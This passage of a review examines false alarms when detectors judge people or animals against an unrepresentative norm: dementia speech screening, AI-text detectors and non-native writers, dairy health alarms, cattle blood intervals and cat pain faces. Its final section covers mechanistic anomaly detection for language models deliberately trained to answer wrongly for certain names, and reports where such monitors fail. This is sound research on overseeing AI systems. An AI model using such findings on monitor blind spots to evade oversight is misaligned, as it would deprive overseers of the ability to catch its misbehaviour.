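### Words, sounds and transcripts

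Pahar and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between multilingual and other speakers with any of three transcription systems, which suggests that poor transcription did not cause the gap. The system that supplied the classifiers' transcripts had an error rate of 39% for healthy people who spoke only English and 37–43% for the multilingual groups. However, the researchers had manual transcripts to check against for only 14 of the 101 South Asian participants, so they could have missed a real difference for that group.

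A classifier that used only measurements of sound showed no significant gap between multilingual and other speakers, but both kinds of classifier that used words showed one. The gap was clearest in some of the memory prompts, the verbal fluency tasks and the reading task.

The memory prompts suggest one way this could happen. When people talked about the news or their school, place names were prominent in the answers of those with dementia. Healthy people who spoke only English also named public figures such as British prime ministers. South Asian participants often mentioned Pakistan or Lahore. A classifier that had linked place names with dementia could therefore have mistaken a normal answer about a school in Lahore for a symptom. Pahar and colleagues say only that such differences may contribute.

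The gap in the reading task could come from mistakes in reading or in transcription, but not from choice of words, because the text supplies the words. Transcription may matter more than the overall error rates suggest, because two groups can have equal error rates but different errors, and some errors may look more like dementia than others. The study also links the high number of dementia labels in the Sheffield South Asian group to a South Yorkshire accent. The classifiers behind those labels worked from transcripts, so an accent could have affected the labels only by changing what the software wrote down.

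Using only sound would not solve the problem. The sound-only classifier was right about 67% of the time on these groups, and since everyone in them was healthy, it must have wrongly flagged about a third of them. It treated the groups more equally mainly by raising many false alarms in all of them. When the researchers trained classifiers on DementiaBank, a public collection of recordings of people describing a picture, even the sound-only version did significantly worse for multilingual speakers.

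The study's main limitation is that it included no multilingual people with dementia or mild impairment, so nobody knows how many such cases the tool would miss. Raising the threshold for multilingual speakers would reduce their false alarms, but the researchers could not tell how many more real cases the tool would then miss. The people missing from the study had been unable to complete the prompts in English, so the current tool could not screen them.

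Recording conditions may also have contributed to the false alarms. Some multilingual participants took the test in busy community centres, where background noise was common and a helper sometimes spoke. A hospital would still have to deal with those conditions, but they would call for a different remedy from a shortage of multilingual training data.

### Can training reduce the bias?

In *The Voice of Equity*, Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues (2026) compared ways of reducing bias in two other speech-screening models. They used recordings of up to 30 seconds from 2,058 people in the United States and elsewhere. About 80% of the recordings were in English, 17.5% in Spanish and 2% in Mandarin. For each group of speakers, they calculated the percentage labelled correctly among healthy people, people with mild impairment and people with Alzheimer's disease, then averaged the three percentages,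 so guessing would score about 33%.

Both models scored about 46% on people over 80 and roughly 77–83% on younger people. Scarcity alone cannot explain the gap, because over-80s made up 35% of the dataset, while the 46–65 age group, which did best, made up only 12%. But a group can be common overall and still include too few healthy people, or too few ill ones, for a model to learn from.

The method that helped most consistently, frequency reweighting, deals with this by making some recordings count more than others during training. The weight for a person in group a with diagnosis y is

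w(a, y) = expected frequency of (a, y) / observed frequency of (a, y)

where the expected frequency is what the dataset would contain if diagnosis were unrelated to group. If over-80s make up 35% of the recordings and healthy people 55%, healthy over-80s should make up about 19%. If they made up only 10%, each of their recordings would count 1.9 times. Reweighting by age raised the over-80s' score to 59% with the first model, SpeechCARE, and 55% with the second, which is based on the speech-recognition model Whisper.

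SpeechCARE did best overall when the researchers combined reweighting with voice conversion, which makes extra training recordings by replacing one speaker's voice with another's while keeping the words. The Whisper-based model did best with reweighting by language alone. The table compares each model's original scores with those from its best method.

| Group | SpeechCARE, before → after | Whisper-based model, before → after |
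|---|---|---|
| Over 80 | 46.2% → 61.4% | 46.5% → 57.8% |
| Women | 57.7% → 69.9% | 60.2% → 68.1% |
| Men | 57.2% → 62.3% | 60.4% → 62.5% |
| English speakers | 57.0% → 66.0% | 62.3% → 67.5% |
| Spanish speakers | 44.5% → 43.2% | 47.9% → 53.6% |

False positives among people over 80 also fell, from about 25% to 23% with both models. But other gaps widened. The gap between women and men grew from negligible to several percentage points in both models, although results improved for both sexes. With SpeechCARE, the gap between English and Spanish speakers nearly doubled.

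The Spanish results may be due mostly to the recording task rather than the language. In over 90% of the Spanish recordings, people read sentences aloud, which gives them less chance to show memory or language problems than describing a picture would. Haghbin and colleagues improved SpeechCARE's score for Spanish speakers to 53% by replacing its general language model with one trained only on Spanish, but no method could recover information missing from the recordings.

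The Mandarin recordings had a more basic fault in that they all came from people with mild cognitive impairment. With no healthy Mandarin speakers to learn from, both models labelled almost every Mandarin speaker as mildly impaired, and none of the bias-reduction methods changed this. The researchers then trained the models further on a separate Mandarin collection that included 40 healthy and 47 impaired speakers. Both models then scored about 83% on a standard measure of accuracy, though the test set had only 19 people.

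These experiments don't show how to close the gap found in Sheffield. Haghbin and colleagues compared speakers of different languages but did not separate people who spoke English as a second language from those who grew up with it.

### When a dialect is mistaken for a disorder

Speech therapists faced the same problem long before anyone used software for screening. In the United States, many Black children grow up speaking African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar and pronunciation. Some of its ordinary features resemble signs of a speech or language disorder in children who speak mainstream American English:

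- A speaker may leave out a form of "to be", as in "she running". Children with a language disorder often leave out the same words.
- A verb may have no "-s" after "he" or "she", as in "he walk". Missing verb endings are another common sign of a language disorder.
- A speaker may shorten a group of consonants at the end of a word, so that "test" sounds like "tess", or say "baf" for "bath". In other children, this can suggest a delay in learning speech sounds.

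A test that counts dialect features as errors will give a healthy speaker of the dialect a lower score. Therapists can avoid this by comparing a child with others who speak the same dialect, or by testing only features that the dialect shares with mainstream English.

In national data, however, Black children were less likely than otherwise similar white children to be identified as having a speech or language impairment. Morgan, Farkas and colleagues (2015) report this in *Minorities Are Disproportionately Underrepresented in Special Education*, which followed US children from kindergarten to the end of middle school. The study compared children by race, not dialect, so it doesn't rule out false alarms from individual tests, but it suggests that missed disorders are at least as serious a problem. A teacher who attributes every unusual sentence to dialect would overlook children who need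 help.

*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 400 studies, reports that collections of training recordings favour prestigious ways of speaking and that speech-recognition systems often make more errors with African American English. A screening tool that relied on these systems' transcripts could treat the software's mistakes as the speaker's, and so once again read a dialect as a fault.

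Lin and colleagues also describe an error that happens before transcription. Many systems decide that someone has finished talking when a pause exceeds the length typical of adult conversation. They cut off a person who pauses mid-sentence because of a cognitive problem, and never receive the rest of the answer. The review also cites evidence from outside medicine that a test taker's first language affects automated scores in tests of spoken English, which some universities use for admission.

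### Essays that are too predictable

AI-text detectors can also misjudge people writing in a second language. Many early ones flagged writing that was too ordinary, because language models tend to choose likely words, whereas the anomaly detectors described earlier flag whatever is rare.

The usual measure is perplexity, which says how hard a language model finds it to predict a text. For a text of N words or word fragments, d₁ to d_N, the average surprise is

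H = −(1/N) Σ log P(dᵢ | d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁)

where P is the probability that the model gave each word after reading the ones before it. Perplexity is e^H. If the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. A detector of this kind has a norm for how unpredictable human writing should be and flags texts that fall below it. Someone with a small English vocabulary may fall below it without any help from AI.

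In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum. TOEFL is a test of English for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, compared with 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14). All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and only two TOEFL essays were not flagged by any detector.

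To test whether word choice caused the false alarms, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' vocabulary sound more like a native speaker's. The share flagged fell from 61% to 12%, even though AI had helped write the revised essays. When they had ChatGPT simplify the words in the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%. This is good evidence that simple vocabulary triggered the false alarms. Rewording also made real AI writing harder to detect. When the researchers had ChatGPT write 31 college admission essays and then revise them in more literary language, the highest detection rate fell from 100% to 13%.

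The two groups of essays came from different tests, and their writers differed in age as well as first language. Both samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

### Does the gap persist?

More recent tests have found that the gap persists in some detectors and has almost disappeared in others. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same two sets of English essays. It wrongly flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The false positive rate for non-native writers had fallen by more than half since 2023.

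Predictability no longer seems to be the main cause. Al Ali and colleagues found almost no correlation between an essay's predictability and Plagramme's score. Even in 2023, predictability may not have explained the whole gap. Using a newer language model, Al Ali and colleagues measured an average surprise of 2.50 for the TOEFL essays and 2.99 for the American ones, with standard deviations of 0.39 and 0.44. If the scores in both sets follow a bell curve, a threshold that flagged 5% of the American essays would flag about 27% of the TOEFL essays, well below 61%. This comparison is rough because the seven detectors used older models and some used other signals.

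Al Ali and colleagues also tested detectors in Czech, where essays by non-native writers were less predictable than those by native schoolchildren. The non-native writers used a limited vocabulary but made many grammatical mistakes, which are hard for a language model to predict. Plagramme flagged 2% of the non-native essays and 1% of the native ones. Among more advanced writers, it flagged none of the non-native essays and one of the 29 native ones. None of the three types of detector was consistently biased against non-native writers.

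One detector looked biased against non-native writers at first. It correctly recognised 72% of the native schoolchildren's essays as human, but only 52% of the non-native writers' essays. However, the native essays contained non-breaking spaces, an invisible formatting character. When the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, the figure for native writers fell to 42%, below the figure for non-native writers. Differences in how files are prepared can therefore create an apparent gap between groups of writers.

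*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 free AI-text detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers of English, including many from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. On those earlier manuscripts, the detectors' false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The study had no comparable manuscripts by native writers, so it shows which detectors are unusable with this kind of text but not whether they wrongly flag non-native writers more often than native writers.

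Professional editors, all native speakers, had also corrected every manuscript. Editing reduced false alarms for one detector, MAGE, from 17% to 8%, but raised them for another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25% to 32%. The increase suggests that polished academic English, and not only foreign-sounding English, can trigger false alarms. The manuscripts came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the researchers.

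The lowest error rates come from companies that sell detectors. Pangram compared its detector with one from Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities use, on texts of at least 300 words. The table shows those figures beside the results for the shorter test essays.

| Detectors and texts | Non-native writers flagged | Native writers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven detectors in 2023, test essays (Liang and colleagues) | 61% | 5% |
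| Plagramme, the same essays (Al Ali and colleagues) | 23% | 0% |
| Turnitin, 300 words or more (Pangram) | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Pangram, 300 words or more (Pangram) | 0.02% | 0% |

Length probably explains part of the improvement, because a longer text gives a detector more evidence. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that Turnitin itself found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. However, *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a test by Stowe and colleagues of sixteen detectors, in which essays by learners of English were still more likely to be labelled AI-written.

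The best independent evidence on current commercial detectors comes from Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026). In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, they ran the detector GPTZero on essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme, submitted between 2020 and 2025. They counted only essays that GPTZero labelled as AI-written with high confidence. It flagged almost none from the three admissions cycles before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT. The false positive rate was no higher for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. These applicants may have written better English than the average TOEFL candidate, so the result may not apply to beginners.

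In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. This gap is more likely to reflect a real difference in AI use than the bias seen in 2023, because the detector flagged almost nobody in either group for the earlier essays, written before ChatGPT.

No detector can avoid false alarms if a group's writing is too similar to AI writing. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) proves this with a lower bound on the group's false positive rate:

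false positive rate ≥ β − TV

Here β is the share of AI-written texts that the detector catches. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the group's writing differs from AI writing, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If a detector catches 90% of AI texts and the distance is 0.6, it must flag at least 30% of the group's own work. The bound sets no minimum when the distance is greater than β, so it is compatible with the low error rates for longer essays. For short answers in simple English, the distance could be much smaller, and even a better detector would have to miss more AI writing to avoid flagging people's own work.

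## Farm animals: health alarms across herds and breeds

Farm animals can't describe their symptoms, and a farmer with several hundred cows has little time to examine each one, so many dairy farms use sensors to pick out the cows that need attention. An alarm developed on some cows may misclassify healthy cows that differ from them, as the Sheffield dementia tool misclassified multilingual speakers. Farm alarms also go wrong simply because nearly all cows are healthy on any given day.

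### From sensor to alarm

Most of this research concerns lameness and mastitis, a painful infection of the udder. Milking machines record the volume, flow rate and electrical conductivity of each cow's milk. Conductivity tends to rise when the udder is infected. Pedometers and collars track walking, eating and lying. Depth cameras measure the shape of the back, hips and tail to estimate how fat a cow is. Software turns these measurements into a score and alerts the farmer when the score passes a threshold.

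The norm for a cow can come from her own past, her herd or other farms. Eckelkamp and Bewley, in *Precision dairy technology-generated health alert accuracy and disease prediction*, tested a commercial alert system that responded to changes in a cow's behaviour. On four Kentucky farms, it raised false alarms in 3–9% of healthy cases but detected only 13–48% of disease. By contrast, Lasser, Matzhold and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating diverse data sources to predict disease risk in dairy cattle*, pooled records of 5,828 animals from 165 Austrian herds.

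Many systems use both an animal's own records and data from other animals. For example, a model may compare today's milk yield with the cow's average over the past week, but learn from other cows how large a drop usually comes before an illness.

### Why most alarms are false even when the norm fits

Post, Rietz and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Low Daily Risk for the Prediction of Treatment Events*, studied three German farms that kept Holsteins, a very common dairy breed. They trained models to predict whether a cow would need treatment for mastitis within three days. They set each model's alarm threshold to catch at least 70% of the days before a treatment on the training farm. When they tried the models on the other two farms, only 7% of the alarms were right.

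The share of alarms that are right depends on three numbers:

share right = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

In this study, the share of cow-days (one cow on one day) with true illness, p, was about 4%. The sensitivity, s, was 67% and the false positive rate, f, was 40%. Out of 1,000 cow-days, 40 would involve illness, and the models would catch 27 of them. They would also flag 384 of the 960 healthy cow-days, so 27 of 411 alarms would be correct.

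The models' false positive rate of 40% is very high, but a mismatched norm seems to explain little of it. When Post and colleagues trained and tested the models on the same farm, the rate fell to 36% and sensitivity rose to 71%. At those rates, about 8% of alarms would be correct.

Even a much better detector with a perfectly representative reference population would have this problem. Suppose it flagged 5% of healthy cow-days and caught 70% of ill ones. Post and colleagues cite a study in which cows needed mastitis treatment on about 0.5% of cow-days. At that rate, the detector would catch 35 of the 50 ill cow-days in every 10,000 and raise 498 false alarms, so again only 7% of alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, it could flag no more than about 0.35% of healthy cow-days.

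Restricting the alarms to cows already treated for mastitis since their last calving raised the share of correct alarms to 20%. The share rose because illness was more common in this group, affecting 13.5% of cow-days. The models were worse at recognising illness in these cows, with an AUROC of 0.65 compared with 0.72 for all cows. The group accounted for only about a third of all cow-days with illness, so a farmer who relied on these alarms alone would get no warning of the other two-thirds.

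A large share of alarms being false is therefore poor evidence that the baseline norm is wrong. A higher false positive rate among the healthy cows of one farm or breed than among other healthy cows is better evidence.

### Moving a model to another farm

Post and colleagues also give false positive rates for each pair of farms. The table compares some of the transferred models with models trained on the farm's own cows.

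| Tested on | Trained on | Healthy cow-days flagged | Ill cow-days caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm A | Farm A | 41% | 72% | 0.70 |
| Farm A | Farm C | 73% | 91% | 0.71 |
| Farm B | Farm B | 26% | 71% | 0.80 |
| Farm B | Farm C | 70% | 89% | 0.74 |
| Farm C | Farm C | 41% | 72% | 0.70 |
| Farm C | Farm A | 20% | 47% | 0.70 |

Farm C's models raised far more false alarms on the other farms, while farm A's models missed more illness on farm C. On farms A and C, the AUROC hardly changed, so the transferred models ranked cows about as well as each farm's own models did. But the threshold no longer fitted, as with the shifted group in the earlier worked example.

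These estimates are uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate of farm C's models on farm B runs from 44% to 96%. Only farm C's models raised more false alarms when transferred. In the three pairings not shown, the transferred models flagged fewer healthy cow-days than the farm's own models and caught fewer ill ones.

Dharejo, Kashongwe and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Farm-Specific Effects in Predicting Mastitis by Applying Machine Learning Models*, using 1.9 million cow-days from four other German farms. They trained six types of model on three farms, tested them on the fourth, and compared the results with those of models trained on the fourth farm's own earlier records. The table shows results for three of the six types on the two farms where they changed most.

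| Farm and model | Healthy cow-days flagged, own-farm model → other farms' model | Mastitis caught, own-farm model → other farms' model |
|---|---|---|
| B, logistic regression | 8% → 12% | 88% → 89% |
| B, random forest | 2% → 14% | 54% → 88% |
| B, neural network | 6% → 20% | 80% → 97% |
| H, logistic regression | 19% → 10% | 71% → 45% |
| H, random forest | 9% → 14% | 49% → 55% |
| H, neural network | 27% → 18% | 85% → 64% |

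On farm B, all six types of model raised more false alarms when they were trained on data from other farms. On farm H, three of the six missed many more cases. Dharejo and colleagues suggest that farm H's different make of milking robot contributed to its poor results. On the remaining two farms, the false positive rate changed by at most three percentage points, though several models missed more cases.

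Mastitis treatment was rare on Farm B, where cows needed it on only 0.13% of cow-days. At that rate, about one in 30 alarms from a random forest trained on the farm's own data would be right, compared with about one in 120 from one trained on other farms' data. Using other farms as the norm made the alarms much less reliable, but because treatment was so rare, nearly all of them would have been false even with the farm's own model.

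Some of the difference between the two versions may come from the test periods. Dharejo and colleagues tested the own-farm models on records from 2023 and 2024, but the transferred models on records going back to 2019. They also counted a cow as ill only on the day treatment began, so an alarm one day early counted as a false positive, as did an alarm for a sick cow that nobody treated. If one farm treats mild cases sooner than another, the same cow could count as ill on one and healthy on the other.

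*Call for machine learning guidelines for precision livestock farming*, by Pastell, Fred and colleagues, describes a study that tried to predict cows' lifetime resilience on 27 farms. Accuracy ranged from 46% to 84% between farms, and the researchers concluded that each farm needed its own model. But accuracy reflects both missed cases and false alarms, so a drop in accuracy does not show that healthy animals were flagged more often. Most of the transfer studies have this limitation.

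### Moving a model to another breed or device

The limitation applies to *Advancing standardized cattle behavior classification with a random forest model* (2026), in which Cornell University researchers used motion sensors to recognise behaviour such as eating, walking and chewing the cud. A health alarm based on eating time would depend on recognising eating. The researchers used five collections of recordings that differed in breed, housing and sensor, training a model on one collection and testing it on another.

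A model trained on a mixed-breed grazing herd was right 95.3% of the time on six Japanese Black beef cattle. A model trained on the Japanese Black cattle was right 47.5% of the time on the mixed-breed herd. A model trained on seven Holsteins with sensors in their noses was right only 2.7% of the time on the Japanese Black cattle, which wore their sensors on the neck.

The high figure may not show successful transfer, because one very common behaviour in the Japanese recordings could explain it. The researchers also report a weighted F1 score of 0.930, which reflects how well a model recognises each behaviour. A model that gave every sample the same label would get the same score if that label were correct 95.3% of the time.

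The low figures cannot be attributed to breed, because the collections also used different names for behaviours and different recording speeds. The model analysed 15 readings at a time, which covered 15 seconds in some collections and 0.6 seconds in the Japanese one. The Japanese collection covered six cows of the same breed wearing the same sensor, yet accuracy was 93.4% when the test included cows from the training data and 61.5% when it did not. Differences between individual cows were enough to cause this drop.

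### Healthy cattle outside the blood intervals

Blood tests provide more direct evidence that healthy animals can look ill when their breed is missing from the reference population. The Belgian Blue is a beef breed with a mutation that gives it about 20% more muscle than other cattle. Most published reference intervals for cattle blood tests come from dairy cows, mainly Holsteins. In *Hematologic and Serum Biochemical Characteristics of Belgian Blue Cattle* (2024), Guyot, Legroux and colleagues compared healthy Belgian Blue and Holstein cows from 20 Belgian herds.

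The clearest difference was in creatinine, a muscle waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. Vets treat a high level as a sign of kidney trouble. The Holsteins' reference interval was 71–130 micromoles per litre, but the 84 Belgian Blues tested had levels from 163 to 319, so a laboratory using the Holstein interval would flag all of them.

Guyot and colleagues attribute the difference in creatinine to muscle. But the Belgian Blues' average was 2.3 times the Holsteins', a much larger gap than the difference in muscle, so muscle may not fully explain it. Belgian Blues also have smaller kidneys. All the cows passed a clinical examination and a test for chronic inflammation, but the study did not follow them to see whether those with the highest creatinine later fell ill.

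The evidence that a separate interval would still detect disease is better for creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle. More than half of the Belgian Blues exceeded the Holsteins' upper limit of 260 units per litre. Their own upper limit was 1,830, perhaps partly because some cows struggled while having blood taken, which also raises the enzyme. All ten Belgian Blues diagnosed with muscle disease at the University of Liège's clinic since 2013 had levels of at least 2,500, so the higher limit would still have flagged all ten.

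Separate intervals for each breed would matter much less for some other measurements. The breeds differed significantly on 17 of the 27 measurements, including red blood cell count, but their reference intervals for that count were almost identical, at 4.7–7.5 trillion per litre for Belgian Blues and 4.7–7.4 for Holsteins.

The study does not show how often vets misdiagnose Belgian Blues, since a vet who knows the breed may disregard a high creatinine result. However, according to *Hematology Reference Intervals for Holstein Cows in Southern China*, cattle vets reportedly still use some reference intervals published in 1966, although many of the values have since changed.

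Working dogs are a similar example. Lenfest, Loftus and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Sex, Age, and Metabolism Relationships to Serum Thyroid Concentrations*, cite findings that about 25% of racing sled dogs have thyroid hormone levels below the standard range. It is unclear whether breeding, training or body condition is responsible. *QimmeqHealth* also found lower levels in healthy Greenland sled dogs than in the breeds used to set the standard range.

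Mullins, Truman and colleagues (2019), in *Validation of a Commercial Automated Body Condition Scoring System*, found that a body-condition camera on one dairy farm was accurate for cows in the middle of the scale but not for thin or fat ones, which farmers most need to find. These errors could occur in any breed, and the evidence on such cameras does not settle whether they misjudge particular breeds.

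### Cats whose resting faces resemble pain

The best evidence on breed and facial expression comes from pet cats. Vets can estimate a cat's pain from the position of its ears, eyes, muzzle, whiskers and head. Breeders have changed many of these features, so one cat's normal face may resemble another's expression of pain.

Finka and colleagues (2020), in *The Application of Geometric Morphometrics to Explore Potential Impacts of Anthropocentric Selection*, tested this with a pain score based on 48 points on the face. The score came from footage of ordinary shorthaired cats after surgery, filmed both before and after they received more pain relief. Lower ears, narrower eyes and a shorter distance between the eyes and mouth indicated more pain. The researchers scored photographs of 475 cats from 19 breeds, all with neutral expressions.

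Flat-faced cats looked more pained on average than cats with medium or long faces. Scottish Folds, which have small, folded ears, scored as more pained than the shorthaired cats that were actually in pain. But Devon Rex cats, which the study also classed as flat-faced, generally scored as less pained than other breeds. A single pain threshold for all breeds could therefore raise false alarms for Scottish Folds and miss pain in Devon Rexes.

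Many of the photographs came from the internet, and the researchers did not know whether the cats were healthy. They excluded cats that looked ill or distressed, but some of the others may have been in pain. The study also found no significant difference between the shorthaired cats in pain and the neutral faces of many breeds. That finding is weak, because each group had only 25 images and the correction for multiple comparisons was strict. Under the same correction, even the shorthaired cats' scores before and after pain relief did not differ significantly.

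A vet examining a live cat may be able to allow for its breed. *Agreement, reliability and responsiveness of the Feline Grimace Scale* (2025) tested a human-scored pain scale on 28 flat-faced cats having eye surgery. Pain relief lowered the average score from 0.56 to 0.38 before the operation and from 0.60 to 0.36 after it. *How facial expressions reveal acute pain in domestic animals* (2025) reports that scores fell from 0.72 to 0.44 when the scale's developers tested it, so the flat-faced cats did not keep unusually high scores after treatment. Their scores from images were slightly lower than those given in person, which suggests that photographs may lead people to underestimate these cats' pain. The study of flat-faced cats had no healthy comparison group, so it cannot give a false positive rate.

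Automated systems may be less able to allow for normal variation. In *Explainable automated pain recognition in cats*, Feighelstein, Henze and colleagues (2023) trained models on 84 cats of various breeds, and the best model distinguished pain from no pain with 77% accuracy. They left out cats with extremely flat faces, so that figure does not cover some of the cats whose normal faces differ most from the rest.

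## Language models: telling a strange answer from a merely difficult question

A Scottish Fold's resting face can look like another cat's expression of pain. Similarly, a language model's internal activity may look as unusual when it honestly answers a hard question as when it misbehaves. Developers can check easy answers more reliably than hard ones, so the examples they trust tend to be easy, and the reference population lacks honest answers to hard questions.

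Mechanistic anomaly detection is an attempt to catch a model's misbehaviour without any examples of it. Researchers first collect a trusted set of inputs on which they accept the model's behaviour as good. They record the model's internal activity on these inputs, then flag any new input on which that activity looks different.

The idea comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. It describes a hypothetical AI system that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. Normally the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. If a thief swaps it for a good fake, the picture stays the same but the reason for it changes, and a detector should flag that change.

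ARC distinguishes looking for unusual processing from looking for unusual inputs, since a model may process an unusual input in its normal way. By that definition, an honest answer to a hard question is not an anomaly. *MAD Agenda*, a set of research notes, adds that many inputs in everyday use differ somewhat from those in training, so a method that flagged a large share of them would be unacceptable. But the detectors researchers have built so far mostly measure how far the model's activity lies from the trusted set, and that distance can grow because the question is new or because the model's reason for its answer is new.

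### Measuring unusual activity

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. A common deviation score for such a list is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where x is the new list of activations and μ is the average list over the trusted set. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each activation varies in the trusted set and which ones rise and fall together. For a single activation, the distance is just the size of the z-score.

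Suppose there are only two activations, a and b. In the trusted set, each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The formula becomes

d² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

An input with activations (1, 1) has a distance of 1.1, while one with (1, −1) has a distance of 3.2. Both points are the same straight-line distance from the average, and none of the activations is unusual by itself. The second point scores higher because one activation is high while the other is low, which rarely happens in the trusted set.

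### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

To test a detector, researchers need a model they know misbehaves in some cases. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when a question mentioned Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. One set of questions asks whether a city has more than 30,000 people. For Bob, the model should say yes whenever the city is in one of the world's ten most populous countries, so some of its answers are right by luck. In the addition questions, the first digit of Bob's sums is one too high, so 12 + 14 makes 36.

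Mallen and colleagues fitted their detector to Alice's questions from the easiest quarter, then tested whether it could tell Bob's questions from Alice's in the hardest quarter. The average AUROC was about 0.95. But the trusted questions mentioned only Alice, so a detector could do well just by responding to the unfamiliar name.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) removed this shortcut by using 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set had easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test had hard questions with 12 other names of each kind, so a harmless test question differed from the trusted set in both difficulty and name.

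The extra names made the task harder. With Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, they lowered the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC or left it unchanged on every dataset except modular addition, arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. Johnston and colleagues think this supports their suspicion that detectors had been relying on the names. But the new Alice-like names could also have made harmless questions look stranger, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

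### Good on arithmetic, mixed on everything else

The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC across all the datasets of 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model from 2024. The best of the other detectors that used only the trusted set reached 0.85 and 0.76. The table shows the average over all such detectors for each kind of question.

| Questions | Mistral | Llama | Did Llama learn Bob's rule? |
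|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (five datasets) | 0.86–0.96 | 0.89–0.97 | Yes |
| Is the city's population over 30,000? | 0.91 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Is the city in the northern hemisphere? | 0.80 | 0.52 | No |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | 0.74 | 0.53 | No |
| Is the review positive or negative? | 0.49 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Is this answer to a science question right? | 0.52 | 0.42 | No |

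Llama's overall average is misleadingly low because, on three of the ten datasets, the model never learned to answer differently for Bob-like names, so there was no misbehaviour to detect. Without those three, its Mahalanobis average rises from 0.74 to about 0.86. The failures on city populations and reviews are more serious, because Llama had learned Bob's rules there and the detectors still did little better than chance.

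EleutherAI, which ran these experiments, reports in *MAD research update 2* that Llama's average activations for Alice and Bob questions were closer together than Mistral's, relative to the overall spread. This explained much of the difference in detection. The group called the results discouraging and lowered the work's priority. Johnston and colleagues suggest that models trained on more text may be harder to monitor this way, but a comparison of two small models cannot settle that.

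Mistral had the opposite problem on modular addition. It failed to learn Bob's rule, yet the detectors distinguished Bob-like from Alice-like names with an average AUROC of 0.88. The difference in activity they found had little effect on the answers, so investigating an alarm about it would have wasted someone's time.

Changing the formula for the score made little difference. Across datasets and layers, results from the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those from the local outlier factor, the nearest-neighbour method. What the detector measured could matter more. On Mistral's sentence pairs, the local outlier factor scored 0.51 with activations and 0.96 with estimates of how much each part of the model affected the answer. But detectors that used these estimates did worse overall, and simply combining the two kinds of measurement brought no improvement.

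### When the right answers flip

On two datasets, the harmless change between the trusted set and the test was extreme. City questions count as easier when the city is larger. All the easy cities had more than 30,000 people and none of the hard ones did, so the right answer was always yes in the trusted set and always no for Alice in the test. In the science dataset, the right answer was yes for over 99% of the easy questions and no for over 99% of the hard ones. Mallen and colleagues had left the city-population dataset out of their detection results because of this kind of change. Johnston and colleagues hadn't intended such a large change but kept both datasets to see how the detectors would perform.

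Mistral's detectors worked well on the city questions. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* shows why by plotting the model's activations along the two directions in which they varied most. About halfway through the model, the first direction separated Alice's questions from Bob's. The second largely separated Alice's easy questions from her hard ones, and EleutherAI suggests that it may track the size of the city. Difficulty changed the model's activations even when its behaviour was good, but Bob's rule changed them more and in a different direction.

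Detection was much worse on the science questions. Mistral's average was close to guessing, and its Mahalanobis AUROC, averaged across layers, was 0.46. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the harmless questions tended to be scored as more anomalous than Bob's. Distance from the easy questions failed as a measure here even though Alice's and Bob's activations were fairly well separated, by a margin that usually went with good detection elsewhere.

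Johnston and colleagues say the reversed answers may have contributed. Bob's rule for science questions is to say yes if the proposed answer appears in the accompanying passage, so he may often still say yes to hard questions. Alice should nearly always say no to them, an answer that is rare in the trusted set. If the activations partly reflect the coming answer, this could make Bob look more normal than Alice. It can't be the whole explanation, because Bob could also keep saying yes to the city questions, and Mistral's detectors did well on those.

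### What a threshold would do to hard questions

A detector with a high AUROC can still flag hard questions. If the two directions in EleutherAI's plot are rescaled so that Alice's easy questions have a standard deviation of 1 in each, a hard Alice question 3 units out in the difficulty direction has a Mahalanobis distance of 3. So does an easy Bob question 3 units out in the other direction. A hard Bob question 3 units out in both has a distance of 4.2.

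The published tests compare Bob's hard questions only with Alice's hard questions. In this example the detector would get a perfect AUROC of 1 on those tests, even though it couldn't distinguish an honest answer to a hard question from a faulty answer to an easy one. A deployed monitor would have to handle honest and faulty answers to easy and hard questions together.

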